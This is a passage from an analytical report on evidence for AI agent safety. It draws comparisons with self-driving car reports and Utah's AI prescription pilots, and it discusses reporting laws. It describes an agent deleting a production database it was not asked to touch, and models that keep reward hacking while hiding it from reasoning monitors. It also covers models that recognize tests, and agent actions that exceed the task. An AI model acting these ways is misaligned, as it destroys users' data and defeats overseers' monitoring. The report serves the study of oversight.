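- what the user had allowed, and what the agent's credentials let it do
- the action itself, who or what approved it, and which safeguards could have stopped it
- who was harmed, for how long, and what was later restored
- how many similar tasks the same version had completed

Public summaries give much less detail than this. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The summary doesn't mention the token or the missing confirmation step. Even the date is unreliable, since AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as Friday, April 25, but April 25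 was a Saturday.

The details matter because they determine the remedy. The developer should change the model's training if its judgment was the problem, and Railway should offer tokens with narrower permissions if the token was too powerful. Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems right for preventing this kind of loss, since a confused employee with the same token could have done the same damage. But the agent also deleted something it hadn't been asked to touch, and better storage rules wouldn't correct that behavior in other settings.

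PocketOS could provide most of the record from its own experience, but not the number of similar tasks that ended safely, which only the companies running the agent and the model can count. The accident shows that such a deletion can happen, but not how often to expect one.

### Monitoring data and evaluation data

Lin and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this is a general problem with AI systems in use. The data a company collects to find faults or comply with a rule may be accurate but unfit for deciding which system is safer. They describe four mismatches between such data and the claims people base on them.

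The proposed remedy is an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true before the data can support a particular comparison. The evaluator starts with a claim, such as that agent A makes fewer mistakes than agent B when paying suppliers' invoices, and then works out what evidence is needed to support it, instead of starting with whatever data exist.

| Mismatch | What can go wrong | What a contract might specify for the invoices |
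|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event doesn't measure the quality in question | Count wrong amounts and wrong recipients, and leave interruptions out |
| Exposure | The evaluator counts events without the opportunities for them | Give errors per 10,000 invoices |
| Domain | The systems worked in different conditions | Use the same kinds of invoice, spending limits and approval settings |
| Capture and governance | Companies find or classify events differently, or control the evidence | Have an outsider check a random sample from each agent |

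The invoice example also shows why the contract has to come before deployment. If a developer never logged the approval setting for each payment, an evaluator can't recover it later. Anthropic has a version of this problem. It can't reliably connect its customers' tool calls into sessions, so it can estimate how many actions are risky but not how many whole tasks ended badly.

Lin and colleagues offer a conceptual proposal that they haven't tried on a real dataset, and they say applying it to AI systems other than cars needs more research. Some decisions also don't require a comparison. If an agent wrongly deletes one database, that is enough reason to narrow the permissions on its access token, whether or not rival agents would have done the same. The contract is most useful when a company claims that its agent is safer than another agent or a human employee.

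### Ten thousand tasks without harm

Suppose a company has settled these questions and tested an agent on 10,000 supervised tasks, none of which caused harm. Under the 3/n rule, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. If the released agent performs a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 harms a day, though the true number could be far lower, even zero.

Agents have a big advantage over cars because they build up experience quickly. At this scale, an agent does a million tasks in a day, and if none of them does harm, the bound falls from 300 harms a day to three. But the company would be collecting that evidence from the public, and someone would have to check the tasks well enough to know that none had done harm.

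Supervision makes the first result less reassuring. Suppose supervisors stopped 20 harmful actions during the 10,000 tasks. The test still ends with no harm, so the bound is unchanged. If the agent then works without supervisors and attempts harmful actions at the same rate, it will cause about 2,000 harms a day, nearly seven times the supposed worst case. The company therefore needs to report the harmful actions its supervisors stopped as well as the harms that occurred.

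Updates weaken the evidence further. Anthropic writes that the efficiency of Claude Code "improves daily", and each improvement changes the system that was tested. If the 10,000 tasks were spread evenly over ten versions, the latest version has done only 1,000 of them, and the bound based on those alone is 3,000 harms a day. Ignoring the older results is too strict if the versions are nearly identical, but the company needs some argument for counting them.

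Trying each update on a small number of tasks first would catch the errors that cause harm most often. If an update makes one task in 100 harmful, a trial of 1,000 tasks will produce about ten harms, and the company will almost certainly notice, provided the harms are visible. If the update makes one task in 10,000 harmful, the same trial has a 90% chance of producing none. After a full release, that update would cause about 100 harms a day.

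Identical copies are also a problem for the 3/n rule, which assumes that failures are independent. Thousands of copies may depend on the same model, login service and websites. If one of these changes in a way the model handles badly, the copies can all fail on the same day, as Waymo's cars did when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

An average of three harms per 10,000 tasks could mean 300 harms every day. It could also mean no harm for 999 days and 300,000 harms on the thousandth, when 30% of that day's million tasks go wrong. If the company spread its test over 20 days, it would have a 98% chance of missing the bad day. For failures like this, which affect many tasks at once, the company has only 20 days of evidence, however many tasks it ran each day. If it saw no bad day in those 20, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/20, or 15%, so it can't rule out a bad day about once a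 week.

| What the company assumes | Evidence that counts | What it can't rule out at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| One version, independent failures | 10,000 tasks | 300 harms a day |
| Only the latest of ten versions counts | 1,000 tasks | 3,000 harms a day |
| Copies fail together on bad days | 20 days | A bad day about once a week, of unknown size |

Running another 10,000 ordinary tasks in the same 20 days would hardly help with the last row. The company would learn more by creating unusual conditions, such as a failed login service or a website with misleading instructions, and by running many copies of the agent at once.

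A developer may also be able to stop all the copies at once. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it trained its models. How much harm a shutdown prevents depends on how soon someone notices the problem. An agent that does a million tasks a day finishes about 700 a minute, so on a day when 30% go wrong, each minute of delay means about 200 more harms.

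## Which distortions would recur with software agents, and which are new?

Companies testing cars in California had some discretion over which takeovers counted, which miles went into the total and whether they had to file at all. A developer reporting on its own software agents would have similar discretion over which interventions and tasks to count and how to label its product. Each of these distortions has been documented at least once in AI products or tests, though not always with agents in the strict sense. Agents also bring a problem that cars don't have, because training can change what an agent writes about its own work. Training an agent on a measure can therefore alter the record that the measure depends on.

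### Interventions under another name

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-thru orders. In January 2023 it told investors that the system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order with the first version of Presto's own software, so on an ordinary reading its non-intervention rate was zero. They still entered about 70% of orders with a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting that June.

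For other units, which ran on a supplier's technology, Presto repeated the supplier's figures without checking them. Some executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

A later chief executive of Presto argued that the human helpers stepped in too often, which made the AI look less efficient and kept it from learning from unusual orders, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Cruise's Kyle Vogt had said much the same about cautious safety drivers. Both may have been partly right, and a drive-thru is a fairly safe place to find out, since a mistake usually means a wrong order. But a company that believes most interventions are unnecessary will also find it easy to leave them out of its reports.

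No comparable case is publicly known for a coding or shopping agent, so the following is inference. A developer could have contractors or a second AI system correct the agent, then report only the corrections that users made. It could also classify corrections as routine feedback. The largest category in Anthropic's sample of interruptions combined missing context with corrections. A developer could call that whole category routine without saying anything false, even if some of the corrections prevented serious harm.

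### Padding the record with easy tasks

An agent's score can rise because the tasks are easy, and some tasks in the well-known test τ-bench require no action. The agent plays a customer service worker for an airline or a shop, and the scoring mostly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the right outcome is no change, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed the retail tasks through the official scorer and found that 5 of 115 passed with an empty record.

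If an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks and passes all of the 38% that require no action, it has completed only 22 of the other 62 tasks in every hundred, or about 35%.

The τ-bench scoring flaw looks accidental, and there is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately padded its safety record. But a developer could easily do so by adding low-risk actions to the total, much as a self-driving car company could add easy freeway miles. Suppose an agent causes 20 harms in 10,000 payments, a rate of 2 per thousand. If the developer also counts 90,000 harmless file searches, the rate falls to 0.2 per thousand, even though the payments are as risky as before.

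Test designers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks more carefully. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) proposes that tests cover structurally different sequences of tool use instead of many near-duplicates, and that tasks be hard enough to separate good agents from mediocre ones.

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, such as ones that sent the agent to a dead search engine. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to exclude some failures. But if the developer alone decides which failures the test caused, outsiders have to trust its judgment, as they had to trust Waymo's simulations.

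### Is it an agent or an assistant?

Tesla stayed out of California's AV data by arguing that its cars only assisted a human driver. Employers can use a similar argument to avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

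The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. Two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the result. If an employer hasn't posted an audit, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

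Nearly all the published audits reported a ratio above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a lower ratio suggests discrimination between groups. This may mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

A rule for agents could have the same weakness if it applied only to software that acts "autonomously". A developer could call its product an assistant, require approval for each action by default, and let users switch that off. This too is inference, but courts have already had to decide whether an agent or its user is acting. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling on Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. The appeals court found that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool, and that under the federal anti-hacking law the user, not Comet's maker Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

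The ruling depended on the fact that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon, and the court said it was not establishing a general legal regime for agents. The ruling doesn't settle who would have to report an agent's mistakes, but a developer could argue by analogy that the user acted and so the user should file. Hardly any users would file, and a reporting rule can avoid this argument by requiring the developer to do it.

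### When training changes what the model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to look for shortcuts such as making a test pass without fixing the program. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found in 2025 that reading the reasoning could catch far more of these shortcuts than watching only actions and outputs. It also tested making the monitoring model's verdict part of the training reward. Light pressure from this reward produced better-behaved models, but under heavier pressure the models kept cheating and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

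Google reported a similar result in October 2026 and gave it as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. In a small training run, separate from any production model, it had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce the company's safety work on its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

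A passage of the report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, the totals would look like this:

| For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
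| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61% figure refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, so the model may also have used fewer of them each time it mentioned a shortcut. Anyone tracking those terms would have reported a large improvement even though the behavior probably got worse during the run.

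In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but it is still one small run, and the 26% is an indirect sign of shortcuts rather than a count of them.

This resembles a safety driver waiting another second to take over because takeovers look bad in the annual report. In both cases, pressure to reduce a warning sign makes it rarer without removing the danger. But the driver is separate from the software under test and has a personal reason to avoid a crash. A company can also retrain its drivers or stop showing them the disengagement rate. The model, however, produces the evidence about itself, and training adjusts it directly toward whatever scores well, so it can distort that evidence without any intention to deceive. The distortion also spreads further,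 because every copy of a model shares the same habits, while a nervous driver affects only one car.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading even when it is left out of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with open models, used a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. With that penalty, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Future models may also produce less reasoning that people can read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

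Cheating may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, such a decline is more convincing when evaluators have inspected the finished work as well as the reasoning.

### Models that recognize a test

A test car's software drives the same way whether or not the miles are reported, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the newer model raised the possibility unprompted less often, in 2.3% of cases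 compared with 11.0%. An evaluator who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give one developer an assessment of whether its frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

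Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

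*Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader is. Test results are still useful, but a clean result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model could tell it was being tested.

### Approval out of habit

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both call this fatigue a core vulnerability.

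*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) experimentally compared three ways of controlling an agent. One group of users wrote their own rules in advance, including which actions the agent had to ask about. In that group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had personally approved 133 of them. A count of unauthorized actions would have missed those 133.

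Weak user review has causes other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (some reports involved both). A prompt might show a short command without showing which files the command would change. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

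Even an attentive user sometimes can't judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier looks fine unless the user knows that the agent pasted staff salaries into it ten minutes earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human reviewer is a meaningful safeguard only if they can look into the process themselves, instead of seeing only what the agent shows them.

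*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to permission prompts in commercial products is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. This spares users the prompts, but it also moves the decisions into a log that perhaps only the developer can see.

### Who holds the logs

The Amazon dispute shows how the records of one agent's work can be split between companies. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, which returns instructions, while the browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), but Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant. Amazon said it couldn't distinguish the assistant's activity from a human customer's. If the assistant ordered the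 wrong product, Amazon would have an order that looked like any other, and Perplexity would have the screenshots that might explain the mistake. Someone studying how often shopping agents make mistakes would need both companies' records.

New York's hiring law has a similar gap. Employers must hire the auditor, but most lease their tools from vendors, and typically neither the employer nor the auditor can see the vendor's software and training data. The city also keeps no central collection of audits.

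### How well supported are the remedies?

The best experimental evidence supports keeping rewards and penalties away from diagnostic numbers. OpenAI and Google both saw reasoning become less informative when training put pressure on it, and Google had a run without the pressure for comparison. That evidence concerns models in training, however, and the case for treating companies the same way rests more on the history of disengagement reports. A regulator still needs grounds for acting, so it could penalize confirmed harms and false reporting, and use interventions and reasoning only to decide what to investigate. But it can't stop customers and investors from rewarding a good number, and Presto reported its number to investors.

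Some evidence also supports using several measures that are hard to improve together. Google found the problem because it compared the model's words with its solutions, and the AI Security Institute learned more by asking about tests than by counting remarks. For an agent that pays invoices, a developer could report harms alongside the share of invoices paid correctly, since an agent that does nothing would look safe if only harms were reported. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing success rates together with where each failure occurred, and releasing complete records of the test runs. These examples come from researchers looking for errors, so they don't show how reliable a set of measures would be when a company wanted to look good, especially if every measure came from the same log.

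Evidence for audits comes from New York, where the state comptroller re-examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. This shows the value of a second review, but not specifically of random selection.

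Random selection lets an auditor detect mislabeled interruptions by checking a small sample. Suppose a developer labeled 100,000 interruptions as routine, but 1% of them were serious. An auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one serious interruption. Auditing ordinary work also makes models less likely to recognize a test, because the auditor doesn't have to stage anything. However, this method can't detect interruptions that the developer didn't log.

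Records kept by third parties would help with that, but the case for them is mostly inferred from disputes like the one over Comet. They also create a privacy risk, since an agent's log may contain someone's emails or medical bills. A third party could instead hold a digital fingerprint of each log, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents. It wouldn't expose actions that were never logged. To detect those, the websites and payment services that agents use would have to keep their own records, and they can reliably tell agents from people only if the agents identify themselves.

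## Do any rules already stage or monitor AI systems in this way?

The closest match is in Utah, where a company began using AI to renew prescriptions in early 2026 and another received permission in October to use AI to write new ones. Both pilots work in stages, much like California's permits for self-driving cars. At first a doctor approves every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. If the AI does well, doctors check prescriptions after they are sent, and later they check only a sample.

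Legally, the pilots are exemptions rather than permits. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates each agreement, and the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. It lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

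### From every prescription to a sample

The first company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for common drugs such as blood pressure pills and antidepressants. Its AI checks the patient's identity, reads a photo of the pill bottle or label, looks up the latest prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

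Nolla Health's AI goes further, because it diagnoses acne and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using the exemption for anything outside its approved proposal. The company and both state bodies must sign any change to that proposal.

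| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | A weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's. The office describes Nolla's checks a little differently. In its version, two doctors approve each early prescription, and the last stage has monthly audits of at least 10%.

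The office has since tightened Doctronic's first gate. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, whereas 250 in total used to be enough. This is a clear improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have helped blood thinners advance, which are also on Doctronic's list and can do far more damage if the AI makes a mistake. California's mileage minimum for a new area or road type follows the same logic.

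A company does not move to the next stage automatically, whatever its numbers or however much time has passed. Doctronic needs the office's approval to leave the first stage, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it was still in that stage seven months after the partnership began.

### What the first results showed

Doctronic's figures for its first five months come from its own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor agreed with 97% of the recommendations.

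The choice between the 91% and 97% figures could determine whether a company advances. To leave its first stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that should block a prescription outright. Another renewal pilot, described by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, needs more than 98% on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic would meet Nolla's 95% threshold with the 97% figure but not the 91% figure, and neither would meet the other pilot's 98% threshold.

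Another problem is that the second doctor reviews only the AI recommendations that the first doctor doubted. This review can raise the agreement rate by overturning those doubts, but it can never lower the rate, much as Waymo's simulations could only remove disengagements from its reports. Sending a random sample of the accepted recommendations to a second doctor would fix this.

There is a good argument for allowing some disagreement between doctors and the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors each accept 91% of recommendations and their doubts are unrelated, both will accept only about 83%. A strict agreement threshold may therefore measure the reviewers' caution more than the AI's quality. A company could also pass by hiring lenient reviewers, which is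 one reason the state has started an independent evaluation.

The AI didn't recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. When it referred these to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor thought it was right 69% of the time and "overly cautious" 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could save patients the time an unnecessary referral takes, but a wrong renewal can harm them. The tuned system would also differ somewhat from the one the doctors tested, and Doctronic's agreement has no clause that returns a new version of the AI to the first stage.

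About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short assessment, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since most of these will be measured in later stages.

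### How much can 100 patients show?

If an AI prescribes for 100 patients and none is harmed, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. After 500 patients with no harm, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Among 10,000 later patients, those rates would mean 300 and 60 people harmed, respectively.

Even this is too generous, because in the first stage a doctor can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Only the second stage shows what happens when a prescription goes out before a doctor checks it.

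| Pilot | Second-stage patients | Highest plausible harm rate if none is harmed | Per 10,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 400 | 0.75% | 75 |
| Doctronic | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction that a careful doctor would have prevented. Nolla's second stage would then have about a two in three chance of ending with no such cases. Some reactions also take weeks to appear, so the pilot's statistics could miss them.

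The first stage measures the AI's judgment better because doctors see every decision. With 100 prescriptions, a company could have five disagreements and still reach 95% agreement. But five in 100 is also consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. The office says its gate requires good results "across hundreds of cases", which would narrow the range of plausible rates.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because it tests the AI only on patients who should trigger one. If only ten of the first 100 patients were pregnant, under 18 or otherwise excluded, and the AI caught all ten, its true miss rate could still plausibly be one in four. The state could get a much better estimate by testing the AI on several hundred invented patients who should be refused. The outside auditors who stress-test the pilots' safeguards could do this without putting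 anyone at risk.

Sampling in the last stage has similar limits. If the AI writes five bad prescriptions in a month and doctors review a random 10% of all prescriptions, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one bad one. At 5%, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the chance is 23%. Sampling will catch a system that has become much worse, but it will miss most individual errors.

All this seems acceptable for acne creams, because most of the likely harms are mild and stop when the patient stops using the cream. It would be alarming for heart drugs or insulin. Nolla's narrow scope probably protects patients more than its 500-patient test does. The office applies the same principle when it chooses pilots, and is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

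### What happens after a bad outcome

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. The report also includes excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must tell the office about complaints and any harm it learns of, but that clause sets no deadline. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can ask for more information and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan isn't good enough.

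The newer pilots have much stricter terms. Companies such as Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns the company to the first stage, where doctors review everything. In California, by contrast, DMV officials had to decide to restrict Waymo after the construction-zone incidents.

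An automatic pause is fast and doesn't require a regulator to confront a company. It is also easier to arrange in medicine, since doctors can take over the prescribing while the state investigates. But it discourages honest reporting, because a company has to bring back doctors for every case if it calls a patient's reaction "severe" and can keep operating normally if it calls the reaction "moderate." The company also has to find out about the reaction. Someone whose face swells up may go to an emergency room and never report it through the app. Similarly, Ford learned of a fatal crash from social media.

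The public can see more of Utah's rules than of their results. Utah publishes its agreements, which list the approved drugs and the figures each company must report, and it has published summaries of Doctronic's data. The office must report its findings to the legislature each year. The monthly reports may be available under the state's public records law, though exceptions apply.

### The doctors' objections

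In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the Doctronic pilot to stop, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and that they could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks.

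That answered the immediate worry but not the longer-term one. The American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication from the drug. It also argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently across real-world patients. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

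The objection about agreement rates is right. A doctor who reviews the AI's summary of a conversation can judge whether the decision fits the summary, but may not notice what the AI forgot to ask. The test therefore needs some cases where a doctor interviews the patient separately. The worry about episodic review is weaker on its own, since a human doctor's refills don't get a second review either. The more important question is whether the AI's record justifies the lighter supervision.

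TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. The office says in its published answers that patients can still sue, that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. It also says the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". Yet in Doctronic's agreement, the state promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. That doctor may still face a lawsuit, but the state has given up some of its own means of holding the doctor accountable.

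The criticism had some effect. The state set up a working group with the medical board, removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and began checking the company's data independently. Nolla's agreement prohibits terms of service that disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Mello is now on the state's advisory group.

The program is growing quickly. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Officials had about 40 more proposals waiting when they asked the medical board for help. A small office may not be able to review that many companies as closely as it reviewed the first.

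Utah can impose all these conditions because prescribing without a license is otherwise illegal. A company that breaks its agreement loses its exemption and has to stop prescribing. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no exemption, so a state had nothing to offer the agent's developer in return for staged supervision.

### Laws that require incident reports

For general-purpose AI, lawmakers have mostly required companies to report serious incidents rather than seek permission. The most relevant laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

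| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2026 in the original text; lawmakers have moved to delay most duties to December 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority |
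| Published | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No general duty to publish reports |

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
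- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

An ordinary agent accident wouldn't count. When the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live data, for example, nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no evidence that the model deceived Anthropic. New York's amended law is based largely on California's approach, so the result there would probably be the same.

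The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the reporting duty in the table applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices, and a coding agent isn't normally one of them. Since August 2025 the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A permanently lost database might qualify as serious harm to property, but PocketOS apparently recovered its data.

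These thresholds make sense for warning governments about disasters, but they are a poor basis for learning how often agents make mistakes. California requires self-driving car companies to report a crash with $1,001 of damage, while an AI developer's agents could cause thousands of $10,000 losses without the developer having to report any of them under SB 53. The law also places the reporting duty on whoever trained the model, so a company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model may know the most about the agent's failures but have no duty to report them.

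None of the three laws requires developers to report how many tasks their agents complete, so even a full list of incidents wouldn't be enough to calculate an incident rate. Outsiders also can't yet judge how SB 53 is working, because companies' reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first summary isn't due until 2027.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The court hasn't decided whether these allegations are true. A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence it would never have put in a report, but it comes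 after the harm has occurred and may take years.

Blycha and colleagues think the deeper problem is that nobody can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible person. Today's technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the permission was valid. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a person or company and lets an agent's authority be revoked. Utah has a simpler version, in which each prescription carries a doctor's name. Blycha and colleagues are promoting the registry, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions. It would help most when agents from several companies work together and each company can blame another.

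### Oversight without a license

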